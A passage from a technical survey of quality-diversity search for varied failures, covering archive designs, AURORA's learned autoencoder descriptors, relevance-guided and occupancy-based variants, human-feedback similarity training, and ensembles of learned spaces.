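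Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe another weakness, which they call erosion. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the most unusual failure in the archive has a descriptor value of 10 and a fitness of 0.5. The next failure is at 8. A newcomer at 9.2 with a fitness of 0.6 is within the threshold of the failure at 10 and can replace it, which lowers the archive's highest descriptor value to 9.2. Over time, such replacements can remove unusual failures and leave slightly more ordinary ones with higher fitness. Preventing this requires extra rules for maintaining the archive.

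An archive without cells can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a 20-dimensional box with sides of length 1, a minimum distance between tests of just below 0.5 leaves room for at least 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, tests, so a tester can fix the archive's resolution or its size, but not both.

### One archive for each measure

Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2025), in *Diverse Level Generation via Machine Learning of Quality Diversity*, avoid combining the dimensions at all. They generated small maps for strategy games and described them by 16 measures, such as symmetry and the distance between bases. Each measure has its own archive with 65 intervals, so there are 16 × 65 = 1,040 cells instead of 65^16. The algorithm repeats these steps:

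1. Pick one archive at random and a parent from it.
2. Mutate the parent.
3. Pick another archive at random (possibly the same one) and calculate only its measure for the new map.
4. Put the map in the matching cell, replacing whatever was there.

A map that is unusual in one respect can become the parent of a map that is unusual in another. The algorithm also keeps a separate record of every playable map it generates. It took 37.5 minutes to produce a million of these, compared with 196.8 minutes for novelty search, which had to calculate distances in all 16 dimensions.

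The smallest box that contained the new method's maps had 2.8 times the volume of the box for novelty search. In 16 dimensions, this requires each side to be only about 7% longer on average, because 1.066^16 ≈ 2.8. The volume also depends only on the extreme values of each measure, which one-dimensional archives reward. The methods differed much less in how evenly their maps filled the space, with scores of 0.292 for the new method, 0.279 for novelty search and 0.277 for random search.

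For testing, the main drawback is that separate archives do not record combinations of descriptor values. Suppose one archive sorts tests by a car's speed into a bend and another by the edge of the lane it drifts towards. Tests can fill the slow, fast, inner and outer cells even if every slow car drifts inwards and every fast car drifts outwards. Neither archive would show that the tests include no slow car drifting outwards and no fast car drifting inwards.

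The method would also need a fitness score. Sfikas and colleagues only require maps to be playable, and a new map always replaces the one already in its cell. In testing, that rule could let a mild failure replace a severe one, although the full record would still contain the severe failure. Calculating one measure at a time may save little when running the system takes most of the computation, since a single run often supplies all the measures.

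### Soft Quality-Diversity

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis remove the partition from the goal itself. They treat each solution as a lamp that lights up the behaviour space around it, with its fitness as the brightness. For solutions with fitness f₁ to f_N and descriptor values b₁ to b_N, the value at any point b is

v(b) = the largest of fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²), for n = 1 to N,

where σ sets how far the light reaches. A solution with a fitness of 0.8 contributes 0.8 at its own position, 0.49 at a distance of σ and 0.11 at 2σ. The Soft QD Score is the integral of v over the whole behaviour space. Adding a solution never lowers it, and as σ approaches zero it becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid.

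Calculating the integral directly is impractical, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler expression, which is a lower bound on the score apart from a constant factor:

sum of all fₙ − sum over all pairs of √(fᵢ · fⱼ) · exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²).

The first sum favours high fitness, and the second pushes similar solutions apart. Two solutions with a fitness of 0.8 and identical behaviour score 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, the same as one alone. They score 1.31 if they are a distance of γ apart. The expression leaves out interactions among three or more solutions, so three identical ones score 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although their true score is still 0.8. The error shrinks as the solutions spread out.

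On a benchmark with 4, 8 and 16 dimensions, SQUAD was slightly behind the best cell-based methods at 4 dimensions and had the highest average scores at 16. Its lead in QD-score over CMA-MAEGA, a gradient-based version of CMA-MAE, was not statistically significant at 8 or 16 dimensions. On a harder task, which used seven measures to generate varied portraits of a film detective, its QD-score was about 2,550, compared with 390 for CMA-MAEGA. The evaluation still used a fixed set of centroid cells to calculate QD-scores and coverage, so those results have the limits that SQUAD was meant to avoid.

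For most testers, the main obstacle is that SQUAD requires the gradients of both fitness and descriptor with respect to the input, which many driving simulators and language models available only through an interface do not provide. The user also has to choose γ, and larger values increase variety but reduce fitness. Similarity still depends on distances in the full behaviour space.

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* replaces the integral with a large set of target points, such as 10,000, and looks for a small group of solutions that together cover them all. It scores each target by the solution that suits it best, so nearby solutions can cover a region together without cell boundaries between them. The method performed competitively with existing algorithms, but it also uses gradients. In 20 dimensions, 10,000 target points also leave gaps as wide as those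 between 10,000 centroids.

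## Learning descriptors from sensor data with an autoencoder

A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, far more dimensions than any of these archives can handle. AURORA, short for Autonomous Robots that Realise their Abilities, compresses such data to a few numbers during the search and uses them as the descriptor. Cully introduced the algorithm in 2019, and *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) extended it.

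### Alternating between search and training

AURORA works as follows:

1. Run a batch of random controllers and record sensor data from each run, such as the path of an object or a picture of the final scene.
2. Train an autoencoder on these records, with an encoder that compresses each one to a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds it.
3. Use the short vector as the descriptor and search as usual, encoding the record of each new solution.
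4. After a set number of rounds, retrain the autoencoder on the records of all the solutions now in the archive.
5. Recompute every descriptor with the new encoder, empty the archive and add the solutions again. If two of them now have nearly the same descriptor, keep only the better one.
6. Return to step 3.

For N records s₁ to s_N, an encoder E and a decoder D, training minimises the reconstruction loss

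loss = (1/N) · [‖s₁ − D(E(s₁))‖² + … + ‖s_N − D(E(s_N))‖²],

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. (Cully's first version used absolute differences.) Grillotti and Cully retrained at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, with growing gaps, because the archive changes fastest at the start. They never reset the network, so each round of training adjusts the previous encoder.

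The sensor record given to the encoder can cover a single moment or a whole run. *AutoQD* (2025) compares its method with two versions of AURORA, one of each kind. In the first, the encoder compresses individual states of the robot to four numbers. In the second, a recurrent network processes every tenth state of a run, one at a time, and summarises them in one vector.

### Keeping the archive at a steady size

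A latent space has no fixed bounds or scale, so AURORA uses an unstructured archive with a distance threshold l. A fixed threshold would not work because if retraining doubled all distances, many near-duplicates would count as new.

Cully therefore recalculated the threshold after each retraining:

l = (largest distance between two stored descriptors) / (K · N_target)^(1/n),

where N_target is the desired archive size, n the number of latent dimensions and K a constant. The formula assumes that the descriptors fill a ball evenly. Learned descriptors do not, and the resulting error grows quickly with n. With more than four latent dimensions, Grillotti and Cully found that the archive stayed almost empty on one task and became unstable on two others.

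Grillotti and Cully replaced the formula with the feedback rule that Janmohamed and Cully later used. With the constant c set to 0.000005, an excess of 2,000 solutions raises the threshold by 1% per iteration. A higher threshold keeps new solutions out but does not remove those already in the archive, so AURORA also rebuilds the archive every ten iterations. If rebuilds were 500 iterations apart and the excess persisted, the threshold would grow about 145-fold, and the next rebuild would delete far too many solutions. Grillotti and Cully observed sharp drops in coverage with that interval. With frequent rebuilds, the archive stayed close to its target size for every number of latent dimensions they tried.

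### Robot experiments against hand-designed descriptors

Cully first tried AURORA on a simulated launcher that throws a projectile. Two numbers, the height and distance of the highest point, fully describe a throw, so they make a good hand-designed descriptor. AURORA received only the projectile's position at 50 moments, or 100 numbers, and compressed them to two. Cully then compared how the resulting archives were spread over the hand-designed space, using the divergence

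Σ E(i) · log[E(i)/A(i)],

where E(i) is the share of solutions in region i with the hand-designed descriptor and A(i) the share with the other method. Identical distributions score 0.

| Descriptor | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, trained before or during the search | about 0.05 |
| Autoencoder, retrained during the search | 0.097 |
| Autoencoder, trained only before the search | 0.528 |
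| The two launch settings | 0.686 |
| All 100 numbers, with centroids from sampled throws | 0.704 |
| All 100 numbers, with centroids from the whole box | 3.2 |

The launch settings did badly because some ranges of them produce nearly identical throws, which filled the archive. An encoder trained on the outcomes avoided this problem.

Grillotti and Cully used harder tasks: a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged robot, and an arm that pushes an air-hockey puck. The hand-designed descriptor was always a final position. AURORA received an overhead picture of the maze or the six-legged robot, or the puck's path, and compressed it to ten numbers by default. On a 40-by-40 grid of final positions, AURORA's coverage was close to that of the same search with the hand-designed descriptor on all three tasks. On the six-legged robot, novelty search with the hand-designed descriptor covered substantially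 more than either of these. The design favoured AURORA's close match to the hand-designed descriptor because the final position could always be worked out from the sensor data.

AURORA also found variety that the final position does not capture. The puck took more varied routes to the same place, and the six-legged robot ended in more varied orientations whenever the latent space had more than two dimensions. In some runs the robot rolled onto its back, although the fitness function only rewarded circular paths. On the air-hockey task, AURORA's more varied solutions had lower fitness than those found with the hand-designed descriptor.

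In the 2021 study, the choice of picture gave AURORA some help, because a person had decided that the end of the run mattered and had placed the camera accordingly. In *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) instead took 18 measurements of a six-legged robot's joint angles, position and orientation at each of 30 moments throughout a run. They compared AURORA with three hand-designed descriptors, each made for a different task: final position for navigation, the share of time each foot touches the ground for fast walking, and final orientation for half-rolls that leave the robot on its back.

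On each task, the descriptor designed for that task had higher coverage than AURORA, while AURORA matched or beat the two designed for other tasks. AURORA found half-rolls, but the searches with the navigation and walking descriptors found none. The fitness function may partly explain this. The study scores AURORA's solutions by the fitness for each task, so in the half-roll runs the search probably favoured robots that ended upside down. The rolls in the 2021 study are therefore clearer evidence that the learned descriptor can lead to behaviour nobody asked for.

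*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige et al., 2022) reports similar results from a larger comparison, which ran AURORA and MAP-Elites on seven simulated tasks and calculated QD-scores in hand-designed spaces. AURORA scored 20% to 36% lower on five tasks, and 9% and 32% higher on the other two. This score favours MAP-Elites, which is built to fill those spaces, so the researchers also changed gravity, weakened a leg or moved the goal of a maze after training, and measured how well the best stored solution performed. On these tests AURORA did almost as well as MAP-Elites.

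*Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) added a baseline that the earlier studies lacked, a descriptor made of randomly chosen parts of the robot's state. Searches with learned descriptors reached a higher best fitness than this baseline on three of four tasks. The learned descriptors therefore contained something useful, though the results varied a lot from run to run.

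All these studies collected skills for a robot, and none searched for failures in a fixed system. The demands on a descriptor are higher in that search because a missed failure may be the only sign of a fault, whereas a robot with thousands of stored gaits can do without one more.

### Variance instead of relevance

The reconstruction loss rewards an encoder for keeping whatever varies most in the data, whether or not it matters to the tester. Suppose each test of a robot arm yields two uncorrelated measurements. One is the brightness of the background, with a variance of 9. The other is 1 if the gripper touches the object and 0 if it does not. If contact occurs in about 1% of tests, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. A tester who reduces the two measurements to one principal component gets the brightness:

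share of variance kept = 9 / (9 + 0.01) = 99.9%.

The descriptor leaves out whether the gripper touched the object. Two tests with the same brightness get the same descriptor even if contact occurred in only one of them, and the search discards whichever has the lower fitness. The archive may then cover every level of brightness but hold no example of contact, even when the autoencoder reconstructs the sensor data very accurately. Any rare yes-or-no event has low variance, so the descriptor can leave it out in the same way, and the failures a tester most wants to find are often rare.

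Rescaling both measurements to a variance of 1 would remove the imbalance here, but it would not remove it in an image. If brightness makes 100 pixels rise and fall together, their shared component has a variance of 100 after each pixel is rescaled, compared with 1 for the contact, so a single component again keeps 99% of the variance.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) explains that an autoencoder with only linear layers arrives at the same solution as principal component analysis. A nonlinear autoencoder could in principle encode both measurements in one number, but training does little to encourage this, because recording the contact as well would remove only 0.01 of a total error of 9.01. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear autoencoders also learned the directions of high variance first.

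"Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception" compared classifiers on TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. A classifier was right 45% of the time when it received only the high-variance part of the images, which accounted for 90% of the variation between pixels. Accuracy rose to 55% with a low-variance part that accounted for only 20%. This mismatch between what reconstruction favours and what classification needs was small for images without a background and grew with backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution. Low reconstruction error also did not guarantee useful features, since models with the same error led to accuracies from 50% to almost 90% on a set of ten ImageNet classes.

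These measurements are of image classification, and the closest evidence from AURORA is the six-legged robot in the 2021 study. With two latent dimensions, the archive covered many final positions but fewer final orientations than with more dimensions. This fits the argument, since moving the robot across the picture probably changes more pixels than tilting it, but Grillotti and Cully did not test that explanation. Adding latent dimensions recovered the orientations but lowered the resolution. In ten dimensions, 10,000 solutions correspond to a grid with only about 2.5 divisions per axis.

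A tester can reduce the problem by recording less, for example by cropping out the background or logging contact forces instead of pictures. But the tester then has to do some of the work of designing a descriptor by hand. Relevance-guided variants of AURORA instead train with added information about what matters.

### Training only on what the search has found

AURORA trains its encoder on the solutions in the archive, so the encoder cannot learn features that appear only in failures the search has not yet found. When the search finds the first such failure, the encoder may place it next to an ordinary run. If the ordinary run has higher fitness, the search discards the failure, so the encoder never trains on it and may place the next failure of that kind near ordinary runs too. This argument follows from the algorithm, but none of these studies measured how often the search loses failures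 this way.

Coiffard and colleagues describe a related problem, initialisation bias. Early solutions tend to be poor and alike, and the encoder learns to tell them apart. It may then map later, novel solutions to a small part of the latent space. To make later training rely on newer data, the researchers periodically deleted all of the archive except the best solution and a random 5% of the rest. This helped the search solve a small maze with significantly fewer evaluations, but made no significant difference on two walking tasks. Deleting solutions also changes which parents the search can use, so the experiment doesn't show that a better encoder caused the improvement.

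Grillotti and Cully examined the encoder more directly. In the maze, some robots that stopped close together were far apart in a two-dimensional latent space, even though the pictures showed exactly where they had stopped. Grillotti and Cully then trained a new encoder from scratch on the finished archive. In plots, the new space matched the maze more coherently, which suggests that the order in which the search found the solutions had distorted the original space.

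Grillotti and Cully tried choosing solutions as parents more often if the autoencoder reconstructed their records badly, an approach that might help find what it had missed. On the six-legged robot, coverage rose faster at first but dropped significantly after about 5,000 iterations. They suspect that the archive filled with outliers, which made the autoencoder worse.

### Coverage in a space that moves

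The reconstruction loss does not determine distances in the latent space. Take any trained encoder E and decoder D, double the encoder's output and halve the decoder's input:

E′(s) = 2 · E(s) and D′(z) = D(z/2), so D′(E′(s)) = D(E(s)).

If the encoder doubles its outputs and the decoder halves them again, the reconstruction stays the same but all distances between tests double. Stretching one axis tenfold or rotating the space also leaves the loss unchanged, as long as the decoder reverses the operation. Which of these equivalent spaces an autoencoder learns depends on its starting weights, its architecture and the order of the training data. Principal component analysis is more predictable because a given set of data fixes the scale and the axes, except for their signs, but new data move its axes too.

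Coverage of learned spaces is hard to compare between systems when each search trains its own encoder. Suppose one driving system fails in a dozen ways and another fails only by running wide on bends. The second encoder has only one kind of failure to represent, and may spread it across the whole latent space according to speed and angle. If the grid is drawn around the occupied region, both systems could then have 80% coverage. The number of stored tests would also be similar, because both searches adjust their thresholds to reach the same target size.

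Boldi and Spector (2023) warn that if each search algorithm trains its own encoder, nobody can tell whether one did better because it searched better or because it generated better training data. They recommend training one encoder beforehand and using it for both algorithms. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and it needs training data that include the behaviours of interest. In Cully's launcher experiment, however, the autoencoder trained beforehand did much worse than the one retrained during the search, perhaps because it had overfitted. Another option is to place both archives on a fixed hand-designed grid afterwards, as Chalumeau and colleagues did, but this has the usual limits of a hand-designed descriptor.

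Limiting drift in the latent space is useful within a single run. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), which studies agents that learn one task after another, trains its encoder with an objective that limits this drift between tasks, so that stored policies remain comparable. This objective does not align two spaces trained separately. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns a structured grid by clustering the latent vectors. The tester can count the grid's cells, but they still depend on the data that the search produced.

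Equal areas of a latent space may not represent equal variety. Coiffard and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit to two numbers. Similar digits such as 3, 5 and 8 overlapped heavily, while 0s and 1s, which are easy to reconstruct, took up a disproportionate amount of the space. A search for misread digits in that space would keep many variants of a 0 and could merge failures on 3s with failures on 5s.

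### Sound synthesis as a test in another domain

*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* applied the same idea to a program that generates sounds. The researchers described each sound by 96 numbers, reduced these to two with principal component analysis or an autoencoder, and ran MAP-Elites on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. They either trained the model once or retrained it at intervals. For comparison, they used a hand-designed grid based on the slope and rolloff of the sound's spectrum (rolloff measures how far the energy extends into high frequencies).

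The table gives averages over five runs of 300,000 evaluations, except for the last column, which probably comes from single runs. Diversity is the average distance between stored sounds.

| Descriptor | Coverage of its own grid | Diversity | Coverage of the hand-designed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, trained once | 75% | 0.51 | 23% |
| Principal components, retrained | 44% | 0.51 | 21% |
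| Autoencoder, trained once | 64% | 0.30 | 16% |
| Autoencoder, retrained | 40% | 0.34 | 22% |
| Hand-designed | 89% | 0.15 | 88% |

These results are direct evidence that coverage of a learned space can be a misleading measure of diversity. Retraining the principal components lowered coverage from 75% to 44% but left diversity unchanged. Retraining moved the axes, so sounds from different cells landed in the same cell and some were dropped. The hand-designed grid had the highest coverage but by far the least diverse sounds.

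Principal component analysis scored higher on diversity than the autoencoder, whether or not the researchers retrained the models. The diversity measure probably favoured principal component analysis, because it appears to be a distance between the same features that the models compressed, and principal component analysis looks for the directions in which those features vary most. The measure also disadvantages the hand-designed grid, because that grid used different properties of the sound. The researchers heard less noise in the autoencoder's sounds but did not run a listening test.

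Cully's robot experiments gave similar results with different measures. On the launcher, principal component analysis came closer than the autoencoder to the hand-designed distribution. On the air-hockey task, it found slightly more varied puck routes, although the autoencoder reconstructed the routes more accurately. Cully's explanation is that principal component analysis has to put the main variation on its axes, while an ordinary autoencoder is not trained to arrange its latent space in any particular way. Principal component analysis is also quicker to train, so it is a sensible baseline for a tester considering an autoencoder. However, it does not solve the problem of relevance, because it would also drop the gripper contact.

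### Axes without names

An autoencoder's latent space can be rotated without changing the loss, so there is no reason for one axis to represent speed and another posture, and each may mix several properties. To check what their two-dimensional latent spaces contained, Grillotti and Cully coloured each solution by its place in the latent space and plotted the same solutions by final position. For the six-legged robot, the corners of one plot were recognisable in the other. This check works when the researcher already has a property in mind, but it is less help to a tester who wants to know what an unfamiliar group of failures has in common.

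A tester can get some idea of what a latent dimension means by changing its value, decoding the result and looking at how the rebuilt path or picture changes. But the decoder is reliable only near its training data, so a point decoded from an empty region may show a run that could never happen. An empty region of a latent space therefore gives an engineer little idea of which test to write next, unlike an empty cell on a hand-designed grid. The method inherently produces dimensions without names, but none of these studies measured how much longer an engineer takes to find and repair a fault with such a map.

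## Steering learned descriptors towards differences that matter

An autoencoder that only reconstructs sensor data may keep the lighting and leave out whether a gripper touched an object. A tester who knows that contact matters needs a way to bring this knowledge into the search without designing the whole descriptor by hand. Researchers have tried several, which differ in what they supply and what it changes:

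| Approach | Information supplied | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance-guided AURORA | Solutions that proved useful for a task | The distances between solutions |
| AutoQD | Every state and action in a run, and the fitness | The data that the descriptor summarises |
| Human feedback | Judgements of which solutions are alike | The training loss |
| Several learned spaces | More than one encoder, sometimes with a user's scores | The number of spaces, and where the search spends its runs |

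### Stretching distances around useful solutions

*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) adds to AURORA a "task solver", a program that uses the archive to do a job and returns the solutions it used. To walk a six-legged robot to a target, the solver repeatedly runs the stored movement that brings the robot closest. For fast walking, it returns the ten solutions that travel furthest. The extended algorithm, RUDA, calls the solver every ten iterations and keeps up to 200 of the most recently returned solutions in a buffer.

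The buffer then changes how RUDA measures distance. For a new solution x with descriptor b(x) and a stored solution y,

relevance(x) = 1 / (mean distance from b(x) to its 15 nearest neighbours in the buffer),

adjusted distance(x, y) = relevance(x) · ‖b(x) − b(y)‖.

Suppose the archive's distance threshold is 1 and two new solutions each lie 0.5 from their nearest neighbour in the archive. If the first has a mean distance of 0.25 from the useful solutions, its adjusted distance is 2 and it enters the archive. If the second has a mean distance of 2.5, its adjusted distance is 0.2 and it competes with its neighbour. The archive therefore fills up near useful solutions and stays sparse elsewhere.

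On navigation, RUDA's archive let the robot reach its targets in fewer movements than AURORA's. On fast walking and half-rolls, RUDA's average stored solution did the task better than AURORA's, even though AURORA had access to a fitness function for each task and RUDA did not. RUDA's fast-walking archive was less varied overall, covering fewer patterns of foot contact than AURORA's, but it covered more among solutions that travelled at least 1.4 metres in three seconds.

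RUDA leaves the encoder's loss unchanged. The buffer affects the encoder only indirectly, because the encoder trains on an archive that now holds more of the useful solutions. RUDA can only enlarge differences that the encoder already records. If the encoder gives the same descriptor to a test with gripper contact and a test without it, the distance between them is zero, and multiplying it by relevance doesn't change that.

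Grillotti and Cully used RUDA to collect robot movements, not to search for failures in a fixed system. A tester could replace the task solver with a program that returns known failures, but the archive would then be most detailed where the tester already knows most. With a threshold of 1, a test at a mean distance of 0.5 from the known failures needs a gap of only 0.5 to count as new, while a test at a mean distance of 5 needs a gap of 5. The first example of an unknown failure would probably be far from the known ones, and if it was mild, it could be rejected in favour of an ordinary test that is not very close to it. Keeping a second archive with unadjusted distances would reduce this problem.

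### Describing a run by its states and actions

*AutoQD*, by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, treats two policies as alike if they visit the same states and take the same actions there equally often. The occupancy measure of a policy expresses this as a formula:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [P₀(s, a) + γ · P₁(s, a) + γ² · P₂(s, a) + …],

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.5, a robot that stands still for two steps and then walks has 0.75 of its occupancy on standing and 0.25 on walking. The experiments used γ = 0.999, so the weights fall slowly. If the agent can observe the full state, each policy that chooses its actions from the current state has its own occupancy measure, so nothing about its behaviour is lost at this stage.

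AutoQD turns the occupancy measure into a descriptor as follows:

1. Run the policy five times and record every state and action.
2. Convert each state-action pair into 100 numbers called random Fourier features. Feature i is √(2/100) · cos(wᵢ · [s, a] + cᵢ), where the algorithm draws wᵢ and cᵢ at random once, before the search.
3. Average these numbers over the runs, using the weights from the formula for ρ. The result is the policy's embedding.
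4. Reduce the embedding to four numbers by principal component analysis, giving policies with higher fitness more influence on the choice of axes. Rescale each axis so that the middle 90% of policies lie between −1 and 1.
5. Search with CMA-MAE on a grid of these four numbers, and repeat the fourth step at intervals.

The random cosines provide a cheap way to compare distributions. Multiplying the features of two state-action pairs and adding up the products gives approximately

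exp(−distance² / 2σ²),

a similarity that is 1 for identical pairs, 0.61 for pairs a distance of σ apart and 0.01 at 3σ. The distance between two embeddings then approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical.

The main theorem in *AutoQD* states that a large error in this approximation becomes exponentially unlikely as the number of sampled runs and features grows, and that the number of features has to grow only in proportion to the number of state and action variables. However, the last step of the proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The proof shows that the squared distances differ by less than 3ε and concludes that the distances differ by less than 3ε/4, but it follows only that they differ by less than √(3ε). For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.17 instead of 0.0075. The approximation still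 converges, but more slowly than the theorem states.

The bound also gives no assurance at the sizes used in the experiments. With five runs and ε = 1, one of its terms alone is 3.2, which is uninformative as an upper limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. The practical checks are more reassuring, since using two, five or ten runs per policy hardly changed the QD-score on a two-legged walking task.

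The theorem covers the 100-number embedding, but not the four-number descriptor that AutoQD derives from it by principal component analysis. This reduction can still drop a rare but important difference. The user also has to choose the state variables, the number of dimensions and σ. AutoQD rescales the state variables to a common range so that those with large values don't dominate, but this gives irrelevant variables as much influence as important ones.

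### What AutoQD found, and what testing would require

In experiments on six simulated robots, AutoQD had the highest QD-score in hand-designed behaviour spaces on every robot. It beat both versions of AURORA and even a search that used the hand-designed descriptors directly. Archive size probably explains part of its lead over that search. The search's grid had ten cells per dimension, and on four robots the hand-designed descriptor recorded contact for only one or two feet, so the grid could store at most 10 or 100 policies. AutoQD's four dimensions allowed 10,000. On the four-legged robot, where both grids had 10,000 cells, AutoQD's policies still filled 2,046 cells of the evaluation grid, compared with 918 for the hand-designed descriptor.

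On two robots, the learned descriptor gave too much space to one kind of movement. HalfCheetah learned many ways of sliding slowly along the ground, and the two-legged Walker2d learned many gaits that relied on its lowest joints but none with large steps. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that stable movements found early shaped the descriptor's four dimensions and left little room for other movements. Weighting by fitness could add to this problem, but removing the weights made no significant difference on Walker2d.

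*AutoQD* also searched for controllers, not for failures of a fixed one. In testing, the policy stays the same while the situation changes, so the one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures does not carry over. The calculation would still work for the run that each test produces, but it has three properties that could hide failures:

- **Brief events have little weight.** With γ = 0.999, a single step has a weight of at most 0.001. A collision that lasts one step barely moves the descriptor unless it changes the rest of the run.
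- **Early failures end up close together.** The weights add up to 0.10 for a run that ends after 100 steps and 0.63 for one that lasts 1,000. Two kinds of early fall can therefore be at most about 15% as far apart as two kinds of full-length run. Dividing by the total weight would correct this.
- **Severe failures determine the axes.** In an archive of 1,000 tests, the test with the highest fitness has 1,000 times the weight of the one with the lowest. If the most severe failures all belong to a known kind, the descriptor will mostly describe variation within that kind.

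### Learning from judgements of similarity

The assessors who helped design DeepHyperion's maps had to name features and rate them. It is often easier to say which of two things is more like a third. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use such judgements to train a linear projection that turns the features of a solution into two numbers. If the judge considers solution 1 more like solution 2 than solution 3, and their descriptors are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the loss is

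max(0, m + dist(z₁, z₂) − dist(z₁, z₃)),

where m is a margin. With m = 1, distances of 2 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.5, while distances of 2 and 4 give no loss. This loss depends on the judgements and not on how much a feature varies. It can therefore give weight to gripper contact even if contact is rare, provided that the features record it and the judges see examples.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, show the judge three solutions and ask which two are most alike and which two differ most. If these are pairs 1–2 and 1–3, the loss is −log P, with

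P = exp(λ · sim(z₁, z₂)) / [exp(λ · sim(z₁, z₂)) + exp(λ · sim(z₁, z₃))],

where sim is the cosine similarity and λ sets how sharply P responds to differences. With λ = 5 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, P is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The projection here is a recurrent network that reads the whole run.

| Task | Number of judgements | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 1,000 | Simulated from the position of the arm's end |
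| Robot in a maze | 200 | Simulated from the robot's final position |
| Image generation | 10,000 | Predicted by DreamSim, a model trained on people's judgements of image similarity |
| Four walking robots | 25,000 | Simulated from the share of time each foot touches the ground |

The first three rows come from Ding and colleagues, and the last comes from Wang and colleagues. No person made any judgements during these searches. At ten seconds each, 1,000 judgements would take a person just under three hours, and 25,000 would take about 69 hours.

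### How well the judgements worked

On the robot arm, the final archive of Ding and colleagues covered 60% of the cells defined by the arm's end position, compared with 19% to 20% for the four versions of AURORA and 80% for a search that used the end position directly. The comparison is biased towards human feedback, because the simulated judge used the same positions as the evaluation. Ding and colleagues collected the judgements over four rounds, so that later judgements concerned solutions the search had found by then. When they collected all the judgements beforehand, on random solutions, coverage was only 34%.

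In the maze, the search with the learned descriptor ended with an archive covering 27% of the cells, compared with 53% for the search with the true descriptor. Counting every solution found during the search, the figures were 51% and 53%. The search with the learned descriptor had reached nearly as many places, but the descriptor merged many of them, so the archive dropped them. A tester who uses a learned descriptor should therefore keep a separate record of every failure.

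Wrong answers are another risk. When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the arm judgements at random, coverage hardly changed, but it dropped to 47% with 10% reversed and to 38% with 20% reversed. Real judges may also share a blind spot, which random reversals do not simulate.

Wang and colleagues checked how often their learned descriptor correctly ranked the three pairs in a triple by similarity. It did so 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the robot, compared with 17% to 37% for an autoencoder and 17% for guessing. MAP-Elites with the learned descriptor reached only a third to a half of the QD-score it achieved with the true descriptor.

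Better agreement with the judge also did not guarantee a better search. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of the method ordered only 35% of triples correctly, compared with 56% for the full version, but its QD-score was 60% higher. On the robot arm, by contrast, Ding and colleagues had found a strong correlation between accuracy and QD-score. Accuracy on held-out judgements is a useful check, but it cannot replace checking what the search finds.

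The image experiment comes closest to testing, because it searches the outputs of a fixed system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its fitness function rewards images that match a text prompt. In a blind comparison, raters judged the resulting images more varied than the best-matching random ones in 67% of answers, and less varied in 25%. The method did poorly on the prompt "an image of urban downtown", where it produced day and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim generalised badly to cityscapes.

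Neither study searched for failures, but the image experiment could do so by rewarding images that don't match the prompt. For example, one prompt asked for a brown car and a red clock, and the generator sometimes made the car red as well. The judges would then have to compare failures, and their answers would depend on how the question was worded. Two car crashes can look the same on video even if one car braked too late and the other never detected the pedestrian. Judges who see only the video would train the descriptor to treat these faults as the same. Training the projection on judgements about known failures also does nothing to preserve features that matter only for unknown kinds of failure.

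### Several learned spaces at once

Any single descriptor favours some differences over others. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer measured this in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, using Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which local rules make patterns grow on a grid. They ran the same search with five descriptors, three hand-designed and two learned, and measured the variety of each search's results in all five descriptor spaces. Each search produced great variety in its own space but little in the other four. The search using a descriptor meant to capture texture in general found only vertical stripes of varying widths.

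Cazenille (2021), in *Ensemble Feature Extraction for Multi-Container Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, trains several autoencoders side by side and gives each its own two-dimensional grid. An optional term in the loss encourages them to differ:

loss = reconstruction error − λ · (spread of the autoencoders' reconstructions around their average).

The experiments used a two-legged walking robot and 2,500 cells in total, regardless of the number of grids. The table gives averages ± standard deviations over 20 runs. A solution stored in several grids counts only once.

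| Number of grids | QD-score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 603 ± 94 | 95% |
| 4 | 505 ± 47 | 77% |
| 9 | 604 ± 31 | 78% |
| 25 | 446 ± 9 | 64% |

Nine grids did no better than one on average, but the results varied much less from run to run. This helps a tester who can run only one search, since a single autoencoder may learn a poor space. The autoencoders in this table trained on reconstruction alone, so nothing in the loss made them differ. With four grids, adding the spread term raised the QD-score from 505 to 539.

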